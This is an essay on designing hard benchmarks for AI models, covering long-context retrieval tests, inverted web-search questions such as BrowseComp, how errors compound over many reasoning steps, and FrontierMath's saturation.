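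Xie and colleagues slightly overstate their findings when they conclude that retrieval is not the bottleneck. Cells that need only one published figure averaged just 32.8%, compared with 26.1% for cells that need a calculation. The time limit may also have lowered scores on every kind of cell, since 30 minutes for 64 cells is 28 seconds each. But the classified failures do show that many errors happen after a model has found what it needs. Such errors were rare for the best models on CORTEX's two-document questions.

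DeepWeb-Bench grades tables, so it doesn't show whether a model can write a good report. A rubric for prose can give separate marks for collecting facts and for using them. DeepResearch Bench II does this with 9,430 rubric points for 132 tasks, according to the *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026). The points cover recall of information, analysis and presentation, and experts spent more than 400 hours reviewing them.

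*MiroEval* (2026), which also grades long reports, found that systems differed most in their ability to make observations that weren't obvious from the material, and less in their ability to gather what a search returned. Covering the topic was also easier than being specific about it. OpenAI's Deep Research scored 78.2 for coverage and 69.1 for specificity.

Writing more is only a partial substitute for synthesis. Longer reports tended to score higher in *LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark of everyday and work-related research tasks. But Hy4 Preview scored 49.7% with about 10,000 characters, while Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro scored 43.1% with about 12,000.

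### Are chained questions too artificial?

One question in MuSiQue is how many Germans live in the former colony on Aruba's continent that belonged to the country Prazeres is in. The colony is Brazil and the answer is 5 million. Someone who wanted to know this would be unlikely to phrase it that way. Gill, Ishmam and colleagues (2026) object more broadly in *The Hard Part Comes After Search* that tasks with a single short answer are a poor match for real work, which is open-ended and usually produces a document, a spreadsheet or a set of slides.

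Their alternative, KNOWS, has 110 tasks of that kind, such as preparing a slide presentation on the history of video games for a class of 12-year-olds. The best system fully completed fewer than 3% of them. This is weak evidence about synthesis, because a presentation can fail over the position of a picture. Each task also took 9 to 18 hours of expert work, and the automatic marker agreed with a human expert on 82% of the individual checks. By comparison, Trivedi's team paid 60 cents to have a four-step question written, and a program can mark the answer.

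Synthesis itself is not artificial. An investor might want to know BYD's profit per vehicle, which takes several figures to work out. The Aruba question is strange because a program joined its facts without considering whether anyone would want the result. Writers can avoid this by starting from real requests. *K2-Horizon* took 565,000 search queries from an existing collection and had a model rewrite them in forms such as comparisons with a related concept or questions about practical applications. It used the rewritten queries to train a model to hold research conversations, but a writer could pick out the ones with short, checkable answers.

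Odd wording could still make a question harder for reasons unrelated to synthesis. When Trivedi and colleagues gave their best model the correct breakdown of each question into steps, its score rose by 9.4 points. The model had trailed people by 28 points, so difficulty understanding the questions accounted for about a third of the gap.

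## Finding one fact in a very large body of text

Most models in the CORTEX tests had more trouble finding the two documents than combining them. A question with nothing to combine can therefore still be hard if its answer is buried in enough text. One question in *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026), a study of people and models searching 800 PDF files, is how many days a sale of pianos at the New Virginia Hotel was due to last. The answer is in an advertisement on a crowded newspaper page. Anyone given that page could answer in seconds, but the collection has 18,619 pages.

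Researchers call this a needle-in-a-haystack problem, and they test it in two settings. In one, the tester puts the whole text into the model's input, and the model only has to pick out the right words. In the other, the model has to use a search engine to find the fact on the web or in a large document collection, most of which it never reads. Above a certain size, only the search engine is practical. According to Agentpedia, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 accept a million tokens (words or pieces of words) at once, or roughly 750,000 English words. The document collection of BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark for models that search, contains about 519 million words, nearly 700 times as many.

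### One planted sentence

In 2023 Greg Kamradt, a software developer, took a long series of essays and inserted a sentence saying that the best thing to do in San Francisco is to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park on a sunny day. He then asked models what the best thing to do in San Francisco is. He varied the length of the text and the position of the sentence, which showed where in a long text a model tended to miss things.

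A test like this takes almost no effort to make, and the answer key is certain because the tester planted the answer. But *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024) points out that the planted sentence is unrelated to the text around it, which makes it easier to find, and that the task is a poor stand-in for real work. RULER, a later set of tests, added other kinds of needle and other artificial tasks. *One Thousand and One Pairs* instead had people who had read a novel write pairs of nearly identical statements about it, one true and one false. Those facts belong to the story, so they don't stand out, but writing the pairs takes more work because someone has to read the book first.

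### Why shared wording makes the search easy

Kamradt's question and his sentence share most of their words, so an ordinary word search would find the answer. *NoLiMa* (2025) argues that many tests with long texts have this flaw, including some that ask about real documents.

Shared wording helps a language model because of the way it reads. For each token it is working on, the model computes a match score with every earlier token, then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. The weights determine how much each earlier token influences what the model writes next. Suppose the needle is a single token whose score is m points above the scores of n other tokens, which are all equal. Its weight is

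w = exp(m) / (exp(m) + n).

Identical words tend to match strongly. If m is 15, the needle gets 99% of the weight even among 32,000 other tokens. A looser association might have an m of 8, which gives the needle 75% of the weight among 1,000 other tokens but only 9% among 32,000. These values of m are invented, and real models repeat this calculation many times with different scores, but the formula shows why extra text reduces the needle's weight much more when the match is weak.

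*NoLiMa* removes the strong match between the question and the planted sentence, so that they share no important word. One planted sentence says that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question is which character has been to Dresden. To connect them, the model has to use the fact that the opera house is in Dresden. *NoLiMa* also removes passages from the surrounding text that might have supported a different answer. GPT-4o scored 99.3% on short texts but 69.7% on texts of 32,000 tokens, a quarter of the length it could accept.

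Small models still show the same pattern in *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026), which compares NoLiMa with one of RULER's question-answering tests.

| Model and test | 4,000 tokens | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, RULER | 86.4% | 82.4% | 80.8% | 77.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, NoLiMa | 36.7% | 32.9% | 27.2% | 17.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, RULER | 85.2% | 80.0% | 77.0% | 75.4% |
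| Qwen3-4B, NoLiMa | 30.6% | 19.4% | 10.3% | 4.0% |

Qwen2.5-7B loses more than half of its NoLiMa score as the text grows, but only about a ninth of its RULER score. Its NoLiMa score is already poor at 4,000 tokens, at 36.7%, so length can't be the only cause. A small model may not have learned where the opera house is. A tester should therefore ask each question with a very short text first, and attribute only the drop from that score to the longer text. Some of the drop seems to come from the search itself. The paper's method, which changes how the model takes account of word positions depending on the question, raised Qwen2.5-7B's score at 32,000 tokens from 17.2% to 29.1%.

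A model can also guess the right person. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) uses a version of NoLiMa with texts of up to a million characters and requires the model to cite the planted sentence as well as answer. In some tests, a second planted sentence contradicts common knowledge, which shows whether the model answers from the text or from memory.

### Keeping track of many threads

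GraphWalks, which OpenAI released in 2025, is hard even though the wording matches exactly. The text is a long list of arrows between points named with random strings of letters and digits. *TrajLong* (2026) describes its two kinds of question. Suppose the list contains A→B, A→C, B→D, C→D and C→E. A "parents" question might be "Which points have an arrow to D?" (B and C). A breadth-first question might be "Which points are two steps from A?" (D and E).

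The model can answer a parents question in one pass through the list, but a breadth-first question requires a new search for every point the model reaches, and the model has to keep track of which points it has already visited. Each search is as easy as Kamradt's, but if the model misses one point early on, it can also miss every point beyond it.

Until spring 2026, scores on the longest breadth-first questions were low. *Claude Mythos Preview*, a summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model, reports that GPT-5.4 scored 21.4% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 38.7% on lists of 256,000 to a million tokens. Claude Mythos Preview scored 80.0%, and 97.7% on parents questions of the same length. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) took the jump as a sign that this kind of test may soon stop being useful. The breadth-first questions have stayed hard a little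 longer than that suggests. Agentpedia gives Claude Mythos 5, a later model, 91.1 on the 256,000-token set but 79.4 on the million-token set, where Claude Opus 4.8 scored 68.1.

GraphWalks is a useful test only if the model has no tools, since a program of a dozen lines would answer every question perfectly. It stands in for work that no short program can do, such as keeping track of which characters in a long novel know which secrets.

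### Building a question backwards

Question writers can't plant a sentence on the web, so they have to make an existing fact hard to find. They usually do this with an inverted question, which they write by starting from the answer. *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (Allabadi, Bradbury and Malof, 2025) describes how writers did this for BrowseComp, OpenAI's benchmark of such questions. The writer picks a person, place or thing, lists some of its properties, and chooses a few that together fit nothing else. The writer then gives those properties in the question and asks what they describe.

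One BrowseComp question asks for a short-lived 1990s television series. One of its actors was born in Tennessee, another was an immigrant from the Caribbean, and a third had a father who worked in law enforcement for more than thirty years. None of these clues narrows the search much by itself. The invented figures below show how the clues work together.

| Clue | Share of series that fit | Series left |
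|---|---|---|
| Shown in the 1990s | | 3,000 |
| Short-lived | 1 in 2 | 1,500 |
| Actor born in Tennessee | 1 in 10 | 150 |
| Actor from the Caribbean | 1 in 15 | 10 |
| Actor's father in law enforcement | 1 in 20 | 0.5 |

Checking a proposed answer takes only ten minutes if the series has five main actors and each biography takes two minutes to read. Checking all 1,500 short-lived series this way would take 250 hours. A sensible searcher would start from one clue instead, perhaps with a list of actors born in Tennessee, so the writer needs to make every clue broad. If the question named the father's police department, one search might find the actor without the other clues.

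Broad clues make it hard to be sure that the answer is unique. In the last row, the number of other series expected to fit by chance, r, is 0.5. The chance that no other series fits is about exp(−r), which here is only 61%. Adding a clue that fits a tenth of all series lowers r to 0.05 and raises the chance to 95%. However, r falls this much only if the new clue is unrelated to the others. A clue about a country singer in the cast would lower it by less, because country singers often come from Tennessee.

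Confirming that the known answer fits the clues doesn't show that it is unique, so the writer has to search for other answers that fit. The writer can go through all the candidates left by the narrowest clues, or give the question to several people and check every different answer they find. If another answer fits all the clues, the question needs another clue. *BrowseComp-ZH*, a set of 289 inverted questions about the Chinese web, went through two rounds of checks for difficulty and uniqueness.

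### BrowseComp

BrowseComp has 1,266 questions and dates from April 2025. OpenAI set its question writers three tests. The answer should not appear on the first page of results for any of five simple searches. Another person should not be able to find it within ten minutes. ChatGPT, with and without browsing, and an early version of Deep Research should all fail to answer the question. The ten-minute test is mild compared with GPQA, where people from outside the field spent over 35 minutes on each question, so most of the assurance that BrowseComp's questions are hard came from testing them on models.

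Most systems at first scored below 10% on BrowseComp, and the best, which used a great deal of computing, scored about 50%. On the Chinese version, GPT-4o scored 6.2% and OpenAI's Deep Research scored 42.9%. Allabadi and colleagues tried a free system that sends a single query to a search engine, opens the top result and answers from that page. It answered none of 60 BrowseComp questions correctly, which is good evidence that the questions are hard to answer with a simple search. Two commercial systems, from Anthropic and Google, also answered none correctly. When the team changed the free system to break each question into parts and search for them one after another, it answered six correctly.

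Scores on BrowseComp have since risen above 90%. Steel.dev, which collects published results, listed GPT-5.6 Sol at 92.2% in October 2026. A table that OpenAI published with GPT-6 Astra lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 90.4% and Claude Opus 5 at 90.8%. With 1,266 questions, the standard error of a score near 90% is about 0.8 points, so these results don't show which model is better. The best models took only about fifteen months to come close to saturating the benchmark.

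### Fixing the document collection

Like other search-enabled scores, a BrowseComp score depends partly on the search engine and on the content of the web, which changes weekly. OpenRouter got its best result, 89.0%, from Claude Opus 5 with Perplexity's search and up to 25 rounds of searching, but the same model may score differently if someone repeats the test next year.

*BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) replaced the live web with a fixed collection of 100,195 documents. OpenAI had published only the questions and answers, so the researchers first had to find the sources. They gave OpenAI's o3 each question and its answer and had it search for pages that supported every clue. Fourteen students then spent over 400 hours checking the pages and looking for missing ones. The final set contains 830 of the original 1,266 questions.

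The team also added decoys, which are pages about the right subjects that don't support the answer. To find them, a model split each question into about seven simpler ones, and the team added up to a hundred Google results for each of those. On average, a question has 6.1 supporting documents and 76 decoys of its own, and the collection also includes the documents for all the other questions.

Because the documents were fixed, the team could change the search engine while keeping everything else the same. They compared BM25 with Qwen3-Embed-8B. BM25 is an older method that ranks documents by the words they share with the query, while Qwen3-Embed-8B ranks them by similarity of meaning.

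| Model | Accuracy, word matching | Accuracy, meaning matching | Searches per question, meaning matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 70.1% | 21.7 |
| o3 | 49.3% | 63.5% | 24.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B (high effort) | 28.7% | 42.9% | 18.4 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5% | 36.1% | 10.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 35.4% | 8.7 |
| gpt-oss-20B (high effort) | 21.1% | 34.6% | 23.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.5% | 10.4% | 0.9 |

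Every model did better with the search engine that matches meaning than with BM25. If one lab had tested GPT-4.1 with that engine and another had tested gpt-oss-120B with BM25, GPT-4.1 would have looked like the better searcher, although gpt-oss-120B is better when both use the same engine.

Like NoLiMa's questions, inverted questions share very little wording with their evidence. When Chen and colleagues used the whole question as the query, BM25's top five results contained 1.2% of the supporting documents, and Qwen3-Embed-8B's contained 14.5%. Nearly all the difficulty is in the search, because GPT-4.1 answered 93.5% of the questions correctly when the team gave it the supporting documents.

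The fixed collection is easier to search than the web. As many as one document in twenty supports the answer to some question, and the process dropped questions whose evidence o3 and the students couldn't find. Chen and colleagues tried adding millions of ordinary web pages. They say this made the collection ten times larger, but by their own counts it was nearly a hundred times larger. With the better search engine, the two models they tested lost two or three percentage points. Both had started at about 10%, so the experiment doesn't show how much GPT-5 would lose. *CORE* (2026) describes a version that uses 553 million documents from a collection unrelated to the benchmark, which would be a fairer imitation of the web.

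The team found faults in the original questions when it checked the evidence. One question asked for a book whose author later went back to acting, but the author and the actor were two people with the same name. The team removed 13 questions because the answer was ambiguous or several answers were right. One of these asked for the username of a story's author, but the story credited three authors. Thirteen is probably an undercount, because the students checked that the official answer fitted the clues and would not have noticed another right answer elsewhere on the web.

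### People and models searching the same PDFs

*Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?*, from March 2026, gives people and models the same task with more ordinary documents. Trained annotators wrote 2,250 questions about 800 PDFs, which include tax filings, arrest reports, menus and yearbooks.

The guidelines for these annotators explain which questions suit a large collection. "What is the title of this document?" is bad because it could refer to any of the 800. "What is the email on page 4?" is bad because it specifies where to look. "What is the email address of Site Director William Wood?" is good because it identifies the fact by its content, assuming there is only one such director. The guidelines also forbid questions that anyone could answer without the documents, such as "What is the capital of Poland?" One of their sample questions, whether Argentina or Brazil has won more football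 World Cups, breaks this rule. Without any documents, six models answered between 9% and 15% of the questions correctly.

Another weakness of the question about William Wood is that a search for his name should find the page. Two-word phrases from a question bring up a median of 24 pages, which a model can easily read, and they find 86% of the pages that contain the evidence. The paper claims that word matching can't solve the benchmark, but it bases this on searches for single words, which bring up thousands of pages. Questions are harder when there is no text to match. One asks which state scored highest for policies and programmes in a 2015 ranking of bicycle-friendly states. The answer is Minnesota, which the document shows only by a dark shade of blue.

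People and Gemini 3 Pro both scored 82.2% using the same word-matching search engine. People could answer about half of the questions after their first query, compared with about 12% for Gemini, which caught up by searching repeatedly. People correctly answered 54 questions that Gemini missed, and Gemini correctly answered 53 that people missed. When a search failed, people changed their approach quickly, while models often just reworded the query. The more successful models changed their queries more from one search to the next.

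People who received the right pages scored 99.4%, so the questions are easy once those pages are found. The paper attributes the remaining 17 points to retrieval. That holds for people, but nobody ran the same test on the models, and the best models also misread pages they had found. Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed to find the right document for 4.0% of the questions and got another 8.6% wrong after finding the right page.

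The study also let models write programs to search the whole collection. Claude Sonnet 4.5 used over 270 million tokens this way, at a cost of $850, and scored 70.5%. With the plain search engine, it scored 80.6%.

### Persistence and trivia

A critic could say that BrowseComp mostly measures how long a model will keep looking for useless facts, such as the name of a forgotten television series identified from the careers of its actors' fathers. There is evidence that persistence affects scores. On BrowseComp-Plus, OpenAI's small gpt-oss-20B model made about two searches per question at low effort and scored 13.4%. At high effort it made 24 and scored 34.6%. By comparison, the best model on FACTS Search needed only 3.4 searches per question. Claude Mythos 5 scored 88.0% on BrowseComp as a single agent and 93.3% as a team of agents, according to R&D World (2026).

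But these questions must measure more than persistence. With the same search engine, GPT-5 made slightly fewer searches than gpt-oss-20B at high effort and got twice as many answers right, so it must have chosen better queries or made better use of the results. Persistence is also useful, since a lawyer looking for one damaging email or a doctor looking for a report of a rare side effect needs a searcher that doesn't give up after three attempts.

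The complaint about trivia is harder to answer. The BrowseComp paper compares the benchmark to programming contests, which are useful for testing programmers even though the problems are unlike most programming work. That seems fair, but it means a high score is only indirect evidence that a model can find the damaging email. Questions about a company's real files would be better evidence, but they take more work to write and the files are often confidential.

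Testers can distinguish skill from persistence by limiting the number of searches and reporting scores at several limits. In the PDF study, Gemini 3 Pro had the best score of any model when it could take ten steps, but it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 with three or fewer.

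## Analysis in many steps

A question that supplies every fact can still be hard if answering it takes several inferences, each relying on the last. In one invented puzzle, everyone either always lies or always tells the truth. Ann says Ben is a liar, Ben says Ann is a liar, and Cal says that exactly one of the two is truthful. Is Cal a liar? Nobody can work out which of Ann and Ben is lying. But if Ann is truthful then Ben is a liar, and if Ann is a liar then Ben is truthful. Cal's statement is true in both cases, so Cal is not a liar.

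### Depth and tedium

Adding up 500 numbers also takes many steps that rely on each other, but it is tedious rather than deep, because the solver only has to repeat a known step. A question is deep if the solver has to work out what the next step is.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested models on a tedious task. They gave models a list of five-letter words, each with a whole number from −99 to 99, then named one word at a time and asked for the running total. Nearly every model got the first total right. But when the models had to answer without writing out their working, even the best, Qwen3-32B, usually made a mistake within 15 turns. Models that reasoned at length before answering lasted far longer. GPT-5 could handle over 2,100 additions in a single turn, and Claude 4 Sonnet could handle 432.

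Tedious questions did separate models in 2025, but a program of a few lines would get every total right. A writer can find out which kind of difficulty a question has by changing the help the model gets. If the score jumps when the model can run code, the question was mostly tedious. If it jumps when the model gets an ordered list of the steps but has to carry them out itself, the hard part was finding the steps.

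### How errors add up

If a model gets each step right with probability p, it gets all k steps right with probability pᵏ. The table compares models that get each step right 95% and 99% of the time. The last column uses the formula from the earlier table of how many questions are needed to tell two models apart.

| Steps | 95% model | 99% model | Gap | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.0% | 99.0% | 4 points | about 144 |
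| 10 | 59.9% | 90.4% | 31 points | about 14 |
| 40 | 12.9% | 66.9% | 54 points | about 5 |
| 100 | 0.6% | 36.6% | 36 points | about 7 |
| 200 | under 0.1% | 13.4% | 13 points | about 26 |

The gap is widest at

k = ln(ln p₁ / ln p₂) / ln(p₂ / p₁),

where p₁ and p₂ are the weaker and stronger models' chances per step. That is just under 40 steps here. Beyond that length the weaker model has little left to lose and the stronger one keeps falling. For models that are right 99% and 99.8% of the time, the widest gap comes at about 200 steps, so the best length depends on which models the writer wants to compare.

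Using longer questions reduces the number of questions needed, but not the total number of steps. Fourteen ten-step questions contain 140 steps, about as many as the 144 one-step questions they replace. If a writer could test each step separately, they would learn just as much about accuracy per step. The reason to join the steps is that real analysis includes choosing the next step, and separate questions reveal what it is.

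Sinha and colleagues turn the formula round to ask how long a task a model can finish with a given chance of success s:

H = ln s / ln p.

A model that gets each step right 95% of the time has an even chance of completing about 14 steps without an error. At 99% the number is about 69 steps, and at 99.9% it is about 693. A short test on which two models score 99% and 99.9% therefore looks saturated, even though one model can complete about ten times as many steps as the other with the same chance of success. By the same calculation, GPT-5 made about a fifth as many errors per addition as Claude 4 Sonnet.

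### When the formula fails

All this assumes that errors are independent, that p stays the same throughout, and that the model never corrects a mistake. Sinha and colleagues state these assumptions and then show that some models break them. They edited the record of a model's earlier answers so that a chosen share of them was wrong. The more errors the record contained, the worse the model did on its hundredth turn, though models that reason before answering didn't have this problem. For the models that did, the formula is too optimistic.

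Checking raises a model's score. If a model gets each step right 95% of the time but corrects four out of five mistakes, its effective accuracy per step is 99%, and its score on ten-step questions rises from 60% to 90%. Running code can replace fifty steps of arithmetic with one step of writing a program. Errors also cluster in particular questions. If all of a model's mistakes fall in the 5% of questions that it misunderstands, it scores 95% however long the questions are.

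MirrorCode, a software benchmark discussed in Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, shows how checking helps with long tasks. A model has to rebuild a program from its documentation and a working copy, without seeing the original code. Models have done this for a program of about 16,000 lines, which one of the benchmark's developers guesses would take an unaided engineer several weeks. A model that got each line right 99.9% of the time and never went back would have about a one in nine million chance of getting the whole program right. But a model can compare its program's output with the original's at any point and fix any differences. Models saturated many of the developer's early tasks before the benchmark's release, though he had expected it to be very hard.

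A long question is therefore more likely to stay hard if the solver can't easily check the intermediate results.

### An answer that is hard to guess

If a solver who fails to work out the answer guesses it with probability g, the score becomes

pᵏ + (1 − pᵏ)g.

If the questions were multiple choice with four options, guessing would shrink every gap in the table by a quarter. At forty steps, the weaker model would score 35% instead of 13%, and more than half of its right answers would be lucky guesses. The puzzle about Cal is even easier to guess, since a coin toss gets it right half the time. A version with twelve people that asks for a full list of the liars has 4,096 possible answers, which makes a lucky guess unlikely.

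A model can reach the right answer through bad reasoning, even when nobody could guess that answer. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected three models' step-by-step solutions to 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Of the 154 solutions with the right final answer, 24 (16%) contained a reasoning error. An error can leave the final answer right if no later step depends on it or if a second error cancels it. The count is somewhat uncertain because the lead author had to settle the label in 16 of the 24 cases, but it suggests that the final answer is a decent guide to the reasoning on questions like these.

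Having a model mark the working as well as the final answer may not add much. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) planted errors in 720 solutions to mathematics problems and gave them to three model judges. Errors that left the final answer correct hardly changed how often the judges accepted a solution. Changing only the final answer cut acceptance to 18% for V4-Flash and 34% for Qwen3.6. Also changing the working to match the wrong answer raised acceptance to 25% and 54%, even though more of the reasoning was now wrong.

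### FrontierMath

FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of original mathematics problems, is the best-known attempt to combine deep questions with answers that are hard to guess. A typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant field several hours, and the hardest take days, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026). Each problem has one definite answer. The model may reason at length and run Python, and it is told to verify the result. It then submits a short program that returns the answer, so nobody has to read a proof or judge whether the answer is right.

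The answers to FrontierMath problems are usually large whole numbers or complicated exact expressions, and Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) puts the score from random guessing at about zero. A model can therefore attempt a problem many times with little chance of guessing the answer. GPT-5 solved 29% of the private problems in Tiers 1–3 in one run and 46% at least once in 32 runs. Epoch AI then tried ten of the unsolved problems another hundred times each, and none of the attempts succeeded. This doesn't prove that the model couldn't solve them. If a problem has ten steps and the model gets each right half the time, it needs about 709 attempts for an even chance of solving the problem once.

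A problem that is hard to guess can still have shortcuts. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 solved two problems by the mathematician Jay Pantone using valid numerical shortcuts he hadn't intended. GPT-5.4 Pro solved another problem after apparently finding a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the work. That is hard to call cheating, since a mathematician would have used the preprint too, but a benchmark that checks only a number can't require models to use the method the author intended. One author found a partial defence. He thinks models failed his problem because they made a plausible assumption without trying to prove it. He had been forced to try in his own research, and found that the truth was subtler.

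FrontierMath appeared in November 2024 with problems from more than 60 mathematicians, and the leading models solved under 2% of them. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes Tiers 1–3 as running from undergraduate problems to exploratory ones for an advanced graduate student, and Tier 4, added in July 2025, as research-level. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, henry's 2026 article for the Chinese outlet QbitAI, reports that most of Tier 4's 50 problems came from professors and postdocs, who each spent some weeks on a piece of research and compressed the result into one checkable question. The best model scored about 5%, and Epoch AI said on its website that some of the problems might remain unsolved by AI for decades.

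They lasted fourteen months. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro held the Tier 4 record for a time with 13%. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives GPT-5.2 Pro's scores as of December 2025, and Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives GPT-5.4 Pro's scores. Claude Fable 5's scores date from June 2026, and GPT-6 Astra's score comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

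| Model | Version of the benchmark | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1 | 29% | – |
| GPT-5 Pro | 1 | – | 13% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 1 | 40.7% | 31.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 1 | 50% | 38% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2 | 87% | 88% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2 | – | 98% |

Part of the jump between GPT-5.4 Pro and Claude Fable 5 came from repairs to the benchmark. In May 2026 Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Version 2, released on June 12, corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the collection. If a third of the old problems really were broken, a perfect solver would have scored only about 67% on version 1, and GPT-5.4 Pro's 50% was better than it looked. In October 2025 Epoch AI had allowed for errors in 10% of the problems, an allowance it considered cautious, and concluded that another 20% were probably too hard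 for the models of the day, but some of those must have had wrong answer keys.

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and can see many of the problems, which could inflate its models' scores. The results don't suggest that this access helped. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 5 of the 28 Tier 4 problems that OpenAI had access to and 10 of the 20 that it didn't.

Tier 4 is now saturated. GPT-6 Astra solved the last problem that no model had solved, one of Pantone's. He said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts but that this solution was close to his own. GPT-6 Astra's score works out to 40 of the 41 private problems. henry puts Claude Fable 5 at 90.2%, one problem more than the 88% in the table. With so few problems, neither figure is two standard errors below GPT-6 Astra's. Epoch AI has moved on to questions that mathematicians haven't solved, in FrontierMath: Open Problems.

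### BIG-Bench Extra Hard

FrontierMath's problems need both deep reasoning and specialist knowledge, so a low score could reflect a lack of either. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) uses mostly everyday material and many different ways of making it harder. It builds on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 reasoning tasks on which the best models had scored above 90%. The original tasks had short questions, and thirteen of them offered five possible answers or fewer. Some also had shortcuts. For example, in a task that involved naming the shape drawn by a series of commands, three line commands always meant a triangle.

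The team replaced each task with a harder one that tested a similar skill, and kept revising until two Google models both scored below 70%. One of the old tasks asked for the value of expressions such as "(not True) or False". The team first made the expressions much longer, but this had almost no effect because the model evaluated them with a line of Python. Replacing some of the "True"s and "False"s with sentences such as "The capital of Canada is Ottawa" did make the task harder. If the model hadn't used code, the team might have stopped at the longer expressions, and the task would have been trivial for any model that used code.

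The table groups the 23 new tasks by the main change, though several belong in more than one row. It gives average scores for GPT-4o and for o3-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering.

| Main change | Tasks | GPT-4o | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| More inferences in a row | Board-game rules with priorities, true-or-false expressions, liars and truth-tellers, moves on a map, linked date sums, sports questions with sub-questions | 27% | 52% |
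| Unfamiliar rules | Invented arithmetic, sorting with an altered alphabet, a new adjective order, an unfamiliar language | 13% | 50% |
| More material, clutter or constraints | Counting objects, tracking objects' properties, swapping partners, damaged tables, hidden shapes, logic puzzles with irrelevant clues, fitting meetings into several calendars | 11% | 63% |
| Finding someone else's mistake | Faulty working on matching brackets | 8% | 55% |
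| Subtler judgement | Causes, ambiguous pronouns, film recommendations, cartoon captions, sarcasm | 46% | 47% |

The third row was nearly the hardest for GPT-4o and the easiest for o3-mini. Extra material was the difficulty that a model with time to reason overcame best. Scores on the judgement tasks barely differed between the two models, but that may not be because the tasks are deep. On sarcasm and on picking the funniest caption, o3-mini did worse than GPT-4o, and which caption is funniest is partly a matter of taste.

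The headline scores look much lower (9.8% for the best general-purpose model and 44.8% for o3-mini) because the team used the harmonic mean, which drops sharply when the score on any one task is very low. Some of those very low scores had little to do with reasoning. Models sometimes did worse than random guessing, mostly because they ran out of output space and produced gibberish before reaching an answer. These results are all from early 2025, so they show which changes made questions harder for the models of that time, not what current models would score.

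### Does length add challenge or ambiguity?

Every added clause can make a question less clear, so a longer question may become ambiguous faster than it becomes challenging. To estimate this effect with the step formula, suppose 2% of steps contain a flaw that makes the answer key wrong or leaves two defensible answers, and that both models are marked wrong on flawed questions. Then 18% of ten-step questions and 55% of forty-step questions are flawed. At forty steps, the gap between the 95% and 99% models falls from 54 points to 24. The length that gives the largest gap drops from 40 steps to about 21, where the gap is 31 points.

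A flaw rate of 2% per step is not pessimistic. If FrontierMath's problems had twenty steps each, a rate of under 3% per step would be enough to produce errors in 42% of them, even though expert mathematicians wrote and checked the problems. The objection is right that longer questions are more likely to contain errors, but that doesn't make them useless. A writer should add a step for the inference it requires, not just to make the question longer.

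To tell which has happened, a writer can start with the wrong answers. If they are scattered, the models are probably making slips. If several models independently give the same wrong answer, and it is hard to guess, something is leading them to it. One of FrontierMath's public problems contained a mistake in its wording, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that several models had correctly solved the problem as printed. They all answered 281,718,171,540, which is too long a number for them to have matched by chance.

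Agreement among models doesn't prove that a question is at fault, though, because models can share a false assumption, as they may have done on the problem whose author had to try to prove it. The writer has to find the first step where the models' working departs from the reference solution and decide whether the question's wording allows that step. According to Marro and colleagues, a question is at fault if it has two incompatible readings, contradictory conditions, or a crucial term that it never defines. Checking one such claim is much easier than checking a whole solution. If the writer can show from the question itself that the departure is a mistake, the difficulty is real.

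Another check is to add a sentence that clears up the ambiguous point without giving away a step. Yeadon and colleagues dropped a question about metal fatigue because its answer key assumed a limit of ten million load cycles, although one million is an equally standard choice. Stating the limit would still have left all the physics to the solver. If models fail a question like that without the extra sentence but answer it correctly with it, the question was hard because it was ambiguous.

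With a batch of questions, the writer can also check for ambiguous steps by comparing how much strong and weak models lose when the questions get longer. If the steps are sound, going from five to ten lowers the score of a model that gets each step right 95% of the time from 77% to 60%, but lowers a 99% model's score only from 95% to 90%. If the added steps have a second reasonable reading, both models should lose about the same proportion of their scores.

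## Questions whose answers the model already knows

A model that can recall the short-lived 1990s television series in the BrowseComp example can skip the long search for it, so the question is easy for that model even though the series is no easier to find by searching.

A model can get to an answer without doing the intended work in three ways:

- Contamination: the question itself, usually with its answer, got into the model's training data.
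- Intrinsic knowledge: the model has never seen the question but learned the facts behind it in training.
- Search-time leak: the model finds a copy of the question and its answer on the web during the test.

The score looks the same in all three cases, but the remedies differ. Blocking websites during a test, for example, doesn't stop the model from using what it learned in training.

### Questions in the training data

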